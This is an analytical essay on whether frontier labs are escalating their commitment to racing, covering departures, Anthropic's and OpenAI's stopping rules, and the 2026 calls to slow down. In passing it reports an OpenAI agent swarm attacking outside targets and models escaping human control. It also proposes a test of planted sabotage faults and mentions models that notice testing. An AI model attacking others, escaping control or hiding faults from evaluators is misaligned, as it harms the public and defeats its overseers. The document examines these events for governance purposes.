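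People who stay have given reasons that don't depend on having chosen the strategy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that more powerful AI will be needed to make later systems safe, though he also favours a slowdown and binding rules for every company. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy working out his views on AI and other questions before joining Anthropic. He formed those views before he had a job or shares at a lab to protect, which makes him a counterexample to the idea that only insiders' biases lead people to accept work at these labs. He was not a random outsider, though, since Karnofsky had already moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic.

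The testimony of people who left and people who stayed shows less disagreement than the headlines suggest. Both groups include people who think that AI could kill everyone and that nobody knows how to prevent it. They differ mainly over whether rivals would behave worse and whether those rivals could agree to slow down. The case for staying at the frontier depends most on these two questions, and a person's view of them could easily result from their decision to stay or leave.

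### Leaving OpenAI to found another lab

Several people who left OpenAI because they rejected the organisation still held to its founding idea and started their own labs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a competitor, in 2021. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence the following month.

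Musk openly complained that OpenAI had become closed and profit-seeking. In March 2023, he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training more powerful models for six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month. Safe Superintelligence criticized other labs by implication when it announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that this focus would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. But it also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

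A charitable explanation is that these people, who knew OpenAI from the inside, may have correctly concluded that it had poor leadership but a sound strategy. They would then have had reason to leave the company but not to give up the strategy. Their departures also show that they could abandon an organisation they had helped to build, which is hard for people who are escalating their commitment.

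The people who left OpenAI did not have to give up their larger commitment to building AI. Sutskever and Musk had helped found the lab on the premise that the right people should build advanced AI, and several of Anthropic's founders had spent years making models bigger. Blaming OpenAI's leaders was consistent with that premise and implied that the people who left were the right ones to try again.

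Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, imagines Anthropic's founders deciding in 2020 that they had to act because nobody else could. Vendrov, who used to work at Anthropic, presents the scene as a guess, so it isn't evidence of what the founders said. It resembles what Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, when they wanted someone to beat Google. If each group starts a lab because it distrusts the last one, the number of racing labs grows even when every founder is sincere.

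Vendrov also suggests a cause that a comparison of individuals would miss. He thinks many people at Anthropic are sincerely trying to do good, but a large organisation can coordinate only around looking good, so it accumulates power wherever this doesn't make it look worse than its rivals. Such an organisation could continue on the same course without anyone misreading the evidence. The theory is hard to test because Vendrov also says that Anthropic makes serious sacrifices to keep its image accurate, and a good company would do the same.

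Others left OpenAI without starting a lab. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and builds no models. Jan Leike left the same year, saying that safety had come second to products, and moved to Anthropic. The people who founded labs could raise enough money and still wanted to build, so they are a poor sample of what OpenAI's former staff think about building frontier AI to make it safe.

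### Rotblat and Feynman at Los Alamos

People working on the atomic bomb faced a similar choice when the reason for their project disappeared. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, described his decision to leave in his 1985 essay *Leaving the bomb project*. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up their project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

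Hardly anyone left with Rotblat. He recalled that some colleagues wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few were afraid for their careers. He thought most were untroubled and content to let other people decide how to use the bomb.

Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, had also joined the atomic bomb project because of the danger from Germany. In a 1981 BBC interview, *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, he said that it did not occur to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. "I simply didn't think," he said, and he called this immoral.

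Feynman's account doesn't fit any row of the table. He had no financial stake in the bomb, had not decided to build it, and does not describe distorting evidence to defend himself. He was absorbed in difficult work and never asked whether the reason for it still held. A lab could continue in the same way if its people were honest but busy, and would answer that question sensibly only if someone asked. This is a more hopeful explanation than self-justification, because a board could fix the problem by setting a date on which the leaders have to answer.

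The comparison with Rotblat has limits. His reason depended on a single fact about Germany and lapsed when that fact changed. Anthropic's main reason is that others will build powerful AI anyway, and its competitors are still building it. The parallel would be closer if every serious rival had verifiably stopped. Those who stayed at Los Alamos could also point to a new reason, the war with Japan, which some of them sincerely believed was good enough.

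Both men were looking back about forty years later, after Hiroshima and the arms race, and may have judged their decisions partly by what followed. Rotblat's departure didn't stop the project either, as the first test came less than seven months later. He had agreed not to tell colleagues his real reasons, so they had no chance to weigh them. Coxon and Zarkesh made their reasons public, and Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Amodei published his own call for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned. He had been moving in that direction for months, though, and the timing doesn't show that Coxon changed his mind.

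### Why a few resignations can mislead

People who leave a lab are not a representative sample of everyone who worked there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of a lab's 1,000 employees (5%) come to believe that its strategy is harmful. Half of them resign, along with 10 of the other 950. Critics then make up 25 of the 35 people who left (71%) but only 25 of the 965 who remain (2.6%). A journalist who interviewed former staff would conclude that most employees had opposed the strategy, while a chief executive who looked at current staff would conclude that almost nobody did.

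Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic. That could mean that well-informed people support the strategy, or that they would lose too much by leaving. Former employees who keep their equity have a reason to hold back criticism, while those who left after a dispute may exaggerate it. Coxon gave up his equity, so he no longer has that reason to hold back, but few others can be expected to do the same.

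Some testimony is also too vague to weigh. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called it "painfully devoid of specifics". A senior safety researcher's departure matters, but without knowing what Sharma objected to, an outsider can't tell whether the problem was the premise, the execution or something else.

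The public testimony gives more support to the suspicion that people at Anthropic, founders or not, have a reason to think too badly of their competitors than to the suspicion that founders read the evidence less fairly than their staff do, which it does not show. Without waiting for more resignations, a board could test this by privately asking founders, newer staff with known shareholdings, former employees and a few outside experts how likely each rival is to keep a verifiable agreement to slow down, and asking again after the rivals have acted. If the insiders' forecasts turned out consistently too pessimistic, Zarkesh would be right about the bias. If the founders also revised their forecasts less than employees with similar shareholdings and starting views, the most likely cause would be the founders' responsibility for the original choice.

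## Checking the stopping rules the labs set for themselves

A board can learn sooner from a lab's stopping rules than from forecasts about rivals, which may take a year or more to check. Stopping rules are the conditions under which the lab said in advance that it would halt or change course. To set one, leaders have to say what would change their minds before they know whether it will happen. If the lab later meets the condition and carries on, or removes the condition as it gets close, outsiders can judge those actions, which are more definite than the leaders' motives.

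### When stopping rules help

In *Deescalation strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw compared six ways of getting people to put less money into a losing investment. The table draws on a later summary by Pala, Vriens and Vennix in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*.

| What the researchers did | Did people put less into the losing course? |
|---|---|
| Had them list the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No |
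| Had them set minimum targets, and change policy if they missed them | Yes |
| Made failure less threatening to their self-image and reputation | Yes |
| Told them their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability | No |
| Told them others would judge how they reached the decision | Yes |
| Told them others would judge how their first investment turned out | No, they put in more |

According to FORRT's entry on *Deescalation strategies*, the failed replication of this study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) tested only the two kinds of accountability in the last two rows, so it doesn't bear on the result for minimum targets. Moser, Wolff and Soucek report in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique* that judging people on how they decide does help, mainly in the later stages of a failing project, but their data came from only 76 students mentoring an imaginary trainee.

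Who writes a stopping rule seems to matter. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) asked senior executives whether to continue with a failing new product. Executives who had written their own stopping rule at launch were still strongly inclined to continue. A rule that someone else had fixed in advance worked much better, as did handing the decision to a new person, but neither completely removed the bias toward continuing. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own rules, the approach that helped least in the study.

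Handing over the decision doesn't always help either. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) gave 123 employees of an engineering firm a case in which the firm had spent $60,000 trying to win a client who now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could stop or spend another $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything. Continuing meant an expected loss of $80,000, compared with a certain loss of $60,000 from stopping. Of the 60 employees told that they had approved the spending themselves, 30 continued, as did 26 of the 58 told that a predecessor had approved it.

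The feedback made more difference. Among people who had approved the spending, 21 of 31 continued after reading that they had shown good judgement, compared with 9 of 29 after reading that they had shown poor judgement. This is the opposite of what Simonson and Staw found when they made failure less threatening. The two groups also read differently worded options, so the praise may not explain the whole gap. Still, a board that wants founders to reconsider should be careful about reassuring them that the original bet was a good one.

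A stopping rule can make people more likely to continue. *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021) reports an experiment in which business students read a case about a new car part that had won less of the market than planned. Some read that its market share had to be at least 25%, and all learned that it had slipped to 23.75%. Of those given the rule, 72.6% continued, compared with 50.8% of those without it. The rule seems to have drawn their attention to a target the product had only just missed, and away from the larger goal it was missing by much more.

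The effect was clearest among students who had inherited the product. Without the rule, 35.5% of them continued, but with it 68.8% did, so the rule removed most of the benefit of bringing in someone new. In a second experiment, the rule was to end the project if its share fell below 10%. The share was 9.5%, and 60% of the students with the rule continued anyway. A rule therefore has to make clear that it applies even when the target is missed narrowly, and someone has to enforce it.

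Still, the evidence for AI labs is ambiguous, which is a good reason to want a standard. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999), in *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality on Escalation of Commitment*, found that people who had received ambiguous results put more money into marketing a software product once the results turned clearly bad. People who had a standard for judging the results did this less.

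A lab could also commit to a serious review instead of a halt. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017) had some participants in a version of Staw's experiment adopt the plan "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" Such plans made people less likely to stick with a failing choice, both in that experiment and in two others based on poker with real stakes.

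Doerflinger and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on both kinds of plan. People who had planned to switch strategy after disappointing feedback did so even when their recent results were improving. People who had planned to think about their strategy switched only when their recent results were getting worse too. A commitment to halt is harder to argue away than a commitment to review, but it will sometimes stop a project that was recovering. Reviewing first avoids that error but relies on the judgement of people who may be biased.

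### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI hoped to build AGI itself, but in its 2018 Charter it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The Charter names nobody to judge whether the trigger has been met, so the decision falls to OpenAI. Its leaders would have to conclude that a rival shared their values, took safety seriously and was ahead of them. Zarkesh's worry that Anthropic has a reason to keep distrusting its rivals applies to OpenAI too. OpenAI could find some fault with every competitor and so avoid the obligation indefinitely without breaking its word.

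The promise would also fail in a close race. Suppose OpenAI gives itself a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gives a careful rival 55%. OpenAI would think it was ahead and keep going. If the rival had made the same promise and its estimates were the reverse, it would keep going too. Both labs could sincerely intend to help the leader and still race until one admitted it was behind.

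OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause, but this doesn't show that it broke its promise, because no outsider can show that the condition was met. Anthropic is the most obvious candidate to trigger the clause, since it presents itself as safety-conscious and its models have taken the lead. If OpenAI's leaders accept that description and think Anthropic has a more than 50% chance of reaching AGI within two years, the suggested trigger has been met. They have not published an estimate of that chance.

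It is also unclear whether the promise is still in force. Altman left it out of the April 2026 principles, and in June OpenAI said those principles guide its work. Yet the Charter, which contains the promise, was still on the company's website that month, introduced as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". Most likely, the company now works from the newer principles and has never formally withdrawn the Charter.

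OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman argue for this limit in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, where they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A limit on what anyone may build could be more useful than a promise to help a rival, but proposing one doesn't settle whether the promise still holds.

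If a company lets a promise lapse instead of withdrawing it openly, it doesn't have to give reasons that people can dispute. A board member or regulator could settle the matter by asking OpenAI in writing whether the clause still binds it and, if not, when and why it stopped.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came much closer to a working stopping rule. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. The policy had a measure, a threshold and a consequence, although Anthropic itself would judge whether a model had crossed the threshold.

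Williams and Freund quote the one narrow exception in the first version, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. In the second version, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate the risk.

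The second exception was broader than the first because it required only a less careful competitor, rather than a bad actor and an impending catastrophe. With several companies close to the frontier, there may nearly always be such a competitor. Anthropic put this broader exception in a footnote, and many readers continued to believe that the company had committed to pause whatever its rivals did.

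On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer contains the commitment to pause. Anthropic will keep some safeguards regardless of what others do, including its existing ASL-3 protections, which are meant to make its models harder to steal and to stop people from using them to make chemical or biological weapons. More demanding requirements, such as security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

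Anthropic also changed how it measures the danger of AI that speeds up AI research. The old policy set one threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has only a higher threshold, set at a model that could achieve in one year what would take two years at the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress.

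It isn't obvious how to tell when a model has crossed this threshold, and reasonable people could disagree about it for months. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark progress, which sounds close to the threshold, but it compared Anthropic with the company's own recent past, not with the industry from 2018 to 2024.

### Karnofsky's reasons and the critics' case

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had also helped METR develop the original idea for such policies. He says the policies were meant to push companies to finish safeguards quickly, give legislators tested practices to draw on, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never one of their main goals. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people a stronger impression.

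Karnofsky's most practical objection is that Anthropic could not have met the next set of requirements in time. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without halting development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The old policy did get many departments to work together on stopping users from tricking Claude into helping with weapons, and he doubts they would have achieved this without it.

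He also thinks that pausing alone would have done little good, because some competitors would have treated it as an opportunity and the public might not have believed the warning. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could stay in this position for a long time, too worried to call its models safe but without enough evidence to convince anyone else that they are dangerous.

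Finally, Karnofsky says the rule distorted the company's judgement. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced a very costly pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

This last argument is the strongest, because it criticises his own employer's incentives and anyone who has worked under a target will recognise the problem. But it supports letting someone else do the measuring. Removing the consequence makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest about the danger, but it also means that less happens when Anthropic reports it.

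The argument that the safeguards were unachievable is weaker. A rule against building something until it is secure is meant for cases where security is difficult, so the difficulty does not make it a bad rule. Karnofsky's real objection is to one lab stopping alone, and whether he is right depends on how rivals would respond.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options for Anthropic: keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it and using the exception when the time came, or dropping it and explaining why. They prefer the last because using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

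They give Anthropic credit for what it added. It now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. But the goals are not binding, and Anthropic largely evaluates its own work. An outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. The policy requires an independent review of a risk report only if both a model could do the work of large, top-tier research teams and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report.

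Critics object that Anthropic benefited for more than two years from a promise, then withdrew it before it ever required the company to pause. They also think a pause by a leading lab would have been a credible warning, whereas few people will notice a report that describes a high risk and then explains why the company is going ahead. Williams and Freund share this second concern, and add that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

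The experiments partly support the critics, because Anthropic has replaced a stopping rule with better information. Boulding and colleagues found that better information did little to reduce executives' commitment to failing products. Pala and colleagues had more success with students. After bad news about a supermarket's strategy, students who received a diagram of how the relevant factors affected one another invested about €433,000 on average, compared with €624,000 for those who received no help. Anthropic's leaders are more like the executives than the students, but the company's reports also inform outsiders, who have no earlier decision to defend.

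### Escalation or an honest correction

There is good evidence that the people who changed the rule believed it was a bad one. Karnofsky publicly called part of his own earlier design a mistake, which is the opposite of self-justification. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, before Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 protections, so he was not reacting to an imminent pause. Anthropic also kept every existing safeguard.

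But Anthropic's leaders were committed to both the rule and the strategy of staying at the frontier. When they saw that the two would conflict, they gave up the rule. Someone escalating their commitment to the strategy would have done the same, and could have sincerely believed the rule was flawed. Karnofsky's early start doesn't exclude this, since he could already see how much the rule would interfere with the strategy.

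Anthropic replaced the rule without choosing another condition for stopping. A climber may well be right to decide at noon that a two o'clock turnaround time was too strict, but one who still means to turn back if necessary will choose another time. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to keep the safeguards it still promises unconditionally.

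Karnofsky thinks that pausing unilaterally could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document. He has low confidence that anyone could turn them into a sound public commitment. That is a fair reason not to publish a binding rule, but he could still give the document to Anthropic's board. The directors could then check each year whether any of those circumstances had arisen, and whether he had changed the document as they came closer.

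Dropping the pause therefore looks like an honest correction of a flawed rule and is only weak evidence of escalation. Leaving the company without any stopping condition is a more serious fault, because if Anthropic's leaders are escalating, they have removed one of the few ways they might have found out.

### Amodei's promise to stop

In November 2026 Dario Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The promise has some value because employees can quote it back to him, and it will be harder for him to argue later that stopping was never an option. It also agrees with what Anthropic wrote in 2023 about the pessimistic scenario, so he did not invent it to answer recent critics.

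As a stopping rule, though, the promise doesn't specify a measure, a date or an outside judge. It applies only if Anthropic changes its beliefs, and the people whose beliefs count may be reading the evidence too favourably. A leader whose commitment was escalating could make this promise in good faith and never have to act on it.

The condition is also nearly impossible to establish. Researchers can show that a particular safety method fails, but there will always be another method to try, so they can reasonably say "not yet" however long they go without success. Without a deadline, the lab can keep building more capable models while it waits.

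Amodei could fix much of this by reversing the burden of proof, so that Anthropic would stop at a set level of capability unless it had shown by a set date that it could control more capable models. Nobody knows enough to choose the level or the date well, but even a poorly chosen date would force a decision, and the company could choose a better one after explaining what it had learned.

### A rule that outsiders could check

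The rule below tests one premise of the labs' strategy, that a lab would notice if its models became dangerous. An outside team takes 40 copies of the lab's newest model and trains a hidden fault into 20 of them, such as a tendency to sabotage safety research. The lab's staff then have four weeks to identify the faulty copies. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Draft rule | How a lab could evade it |
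|---|---|---|
| What is measured | How many of the 20 faulty copies the staff identify, and how many of the 20 sound ones they wrongly accuse | Prepare the staff for the kinds of fault that the outside team usually plants |
| Threshold | At least 16 faulty copies found and at most 2 sound ones accused; finding 15 is a failure | Call 15 close enough, or repeat the test until it passes |
| Review date | 1 June and 1 December each year from 2027, and before any training run with more than twice the computing power of the last model tested; a missing result is a failure | Divide a large run into several small ones, or call a new model an update |
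| Who decides | Three people with no shares in any AI company, two chosen by a government agency and one by the lab | Withhold information, or choose someone who hopes to work for the lab |
| What follows | Within a week, the lab stops training more capable models for at least 90 days and until it passes; it may keep selling existing models and doing safety research | Relabel capabilities work as safety research, or move the training to a partner company |
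| How the rule may change | The lab can tighten it at once; loosening it requires the panel's consent and 12 months' public notice | Loosen it early, long before a test it expects to fail |

The threshold has to allow for luck, because a lab that can find only 60% of such faults would still identify 16 or more about 5% of the time, leaving aside false accusations. If it could take the test four times, it would have about a 19% chance of passing at least once. After a failure, the panel should therefore require two passes in a row, with new faults each time. The threshold is fair to a competent lab, since one that can find 90% of the faults would fail only about 4% of the time.

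The panel decides only whether the lab passed, not whether a pause would be wise, because the lab decided that when it adopted the rule. This combines the two measures that worked best on the executives, a rule fixed in advance and a new person to apply it. The lab should also let the agency set the threshold, since rules that people wrote for themselves had little effect.

Outside judges need access, and labs have begun to give it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how four outside organisations are to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, with procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. A lab could still redact the most important evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. The panel should therefore see everything and have the power to count missing evidence as a failure.

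The pause is only 90 days because a lab that had to stop for years after failing would be more likely to abandon the rule than obey it. Everyone involved would be under the kind of pressure Karnofsky describes. A lab with a lead of several months could accept the shorter pause. To keep a lab from moving the work elsewhere, the rule should limit the total computing power the lab may use for training, including through partners and for anything it calls safety research.

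The lab will probably ask for an exception that applies when a reckless rival is about to overtake it. This is reasonable, but such a clause can easily cover the normal state of the industry, as Anthropic's second exception shows. The panel, not the lab, should decide whether to grant the exception. The lab would have to name the rival and show why continuing its own training would reduce the danger, and any exception would end at the next review date.

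A pass would be only weak evidence that the lab's models are safe. Planted faults may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident, particularly in a model that can tell when people are testing it. A pass also wouldn't show whether the lab is speeding up a race, which would need a separate rule with its own measure. A failure would be much more informative, because a lab that can't find planted faults has little basis for saying it would notice accidental ones.

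A lab that plans well ahead can loosen a rule despite any notice period. Karnofsky began arguing for version 3.0 a year before Anthropic adopted it, so the company could easily have given 12 months' notice. But the old commitment to pause would then have remained in force until February 2027, and critics, employees and legislators would have had that year to object or propose a better rule.

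## Judging whether the 2026 calls to slow down are a change of course

In September 2026 the chief executives of both labs said that AI development should slow down. They may have reconsidered their original bet or found another way to defend it. It is better to decide what would count as a change of course before reading what they wrote, because a reader may otherwise end up judging how sincere it sounds.

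### Setting the test

Suppose someone who drives to work complains that the city has too many cars. They give up nothing by calling for a congestion charge until the council adopts one. Taking the bus on Fridays would inconvenience them from the first week, whatever other drivers do, but they might still believe they need the car.

An observer can ask three similar questions about anything a lab does in the name of slowing down:

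1. Does it cost the lab something, such as time, sales, staff or secrecy?
2. Would the lab do it even if rivals and governments did nothing?
3. Have the leaders revised the belief that was in doubt, that the world is safer with their lab building at the frontier?

A lab that calls for a slowdown but does nothing else has changed only what it says. If it also gives something up without waiting for other labs to do the same, it has changed its behaviour. It might, for example, slow its own work, which can be better than either leaving the field or racing. It has changed its strategy only if its leaders also revise the belief behind that strategy. They have no reason to revise the belief if it is correct, so keeping it isn't proof of escalation.

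Supporting "pacing" does not by itself commit a lab to much. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, favours the general idea but complains that nobody knows what it means or how to carry it out. He writes that it is much harder to defend any particular mechanism than to endorse pacing.

### Amodei's first essay and the replies

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

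He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever others did. The limits on pace, which matter most for a slowdown, depended on other companies and on government support.

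Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

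This is a good argument for saving time now, and it fits what Anthropic wrote in 2023 about needing capable models for safety research. It is a weaker defence of the years in between. If the labs brought today's models forward by a year, safety researchers may have lost little, because they can study those models now. But legislators, courts and security engineers lost a year of preparation that they could have done without a frontier model. The investment that the race attracted may also have made AI development faster now.

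According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with Amodei's essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. The day before the essay, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs (relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026), so he was not simply following Amodei.

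In public, Altman was careful to limit what he had agreed to. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that he expected the new focus on safety to involve a tradeoff, but thought it worth making to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

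Altman also made a specific promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. In November, OpenAI described how it would place four outside organisations inside the company. Defenders of the race to the top can fairly cite this, because the promise came on the same day as Anthropic's. The example is imperfect because OpenAI also had political reasons to follow through, since companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

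### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic kept its promise about a month later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that a team from METR now has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments, and that Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices.

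Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, expects this arrangement to fail. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires their presence and can impose enormous fines. Without that government backing, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. He argues that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff, do similar work and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, he thinks someone with a large interest in Anthropic will probably be paying them.

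The results so far are better than Karpf predicted, though it is early. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to volunteer. Anthropic could redact non-public details, and it heavily redacted METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's research speed. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

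Outsiders now have a better chance of hearing about a problem, but METR can't make Anthropic act on it. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. This is correct, and since February Anthropic's safety policy has not committed the company to pause when a model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards.

### The measures of November 2026

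On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and announced that Anthropic had begun to slow down in a few ways without waiting for others. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the largest of these measures, postponing pretraining from November to January. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it could then provide. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a long time when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

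Parekh lists Anthropic's other measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, although safety and security teams may use it immediately. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments and doesn't promise to make them permanent.

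One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the time on later stages of training. Another replied that if such a public pause were fake, someone at Anthropic would be tempted to expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection against a fake pause, but the METR team could settle the question by confirming when Anthropic had originally planned to begin the run.

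If the delay is real, it is small compared with the recent speed-up. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, even if the company stopped all work for six weeks, it would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace in a year. It would have to stop for half the year to return to the pace of 2025. The actual delay affects only pretraining. Six weeks is between 6% and 12% of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

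Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in capabilities research, whereas Anthropic will accept 14 days on its own. If a lab trained a model that advanced the frontier every 91 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of that research 15% of the time, compared with 66% for a 60-day wait and nearly 100% for a 90-day wait. This difference makes sense for someone who believes restraint by one lab achieves little, but it means that most of the slowdown Amodei calls for would come only from a law.

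It is hard to tell how much the measures cost. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Investors may have welcomed the lower risk of a disaster or a lawsuit, or they may have been reacting to something else. The rise suggests that shareholders did not expect the delay to require a large sacrifice, but one day's price can't show that the delay cost nothing.

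Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February, then held back a training run in November because it judged its security and alignment inadequate. The delay gives some reason to think Williams and Freund were too pessimistic when they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old rule. But the old rule would have let outsiders say when a pause was due, whereas in November Anthropic chose both the standard and the date.

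### What OpenAI did

OpenAI's clearest action was publishing its pretraining loss in November, which prompted a similar disclosure from Anthropic. Publishing it did not slow anything down, but a limit on the pace of AI would need a metric of this kind.

OpenAI has also let outsiders attack its safeguards. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. METR published the work in October.

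Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI had already paused some development after its models escaped human control. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that OpenAI's safety problems had held it up for about as long as Anthropic's delay. But a company would probably pause after such an incident under any strategy, so OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of its intentions than a delay that no incident forced.

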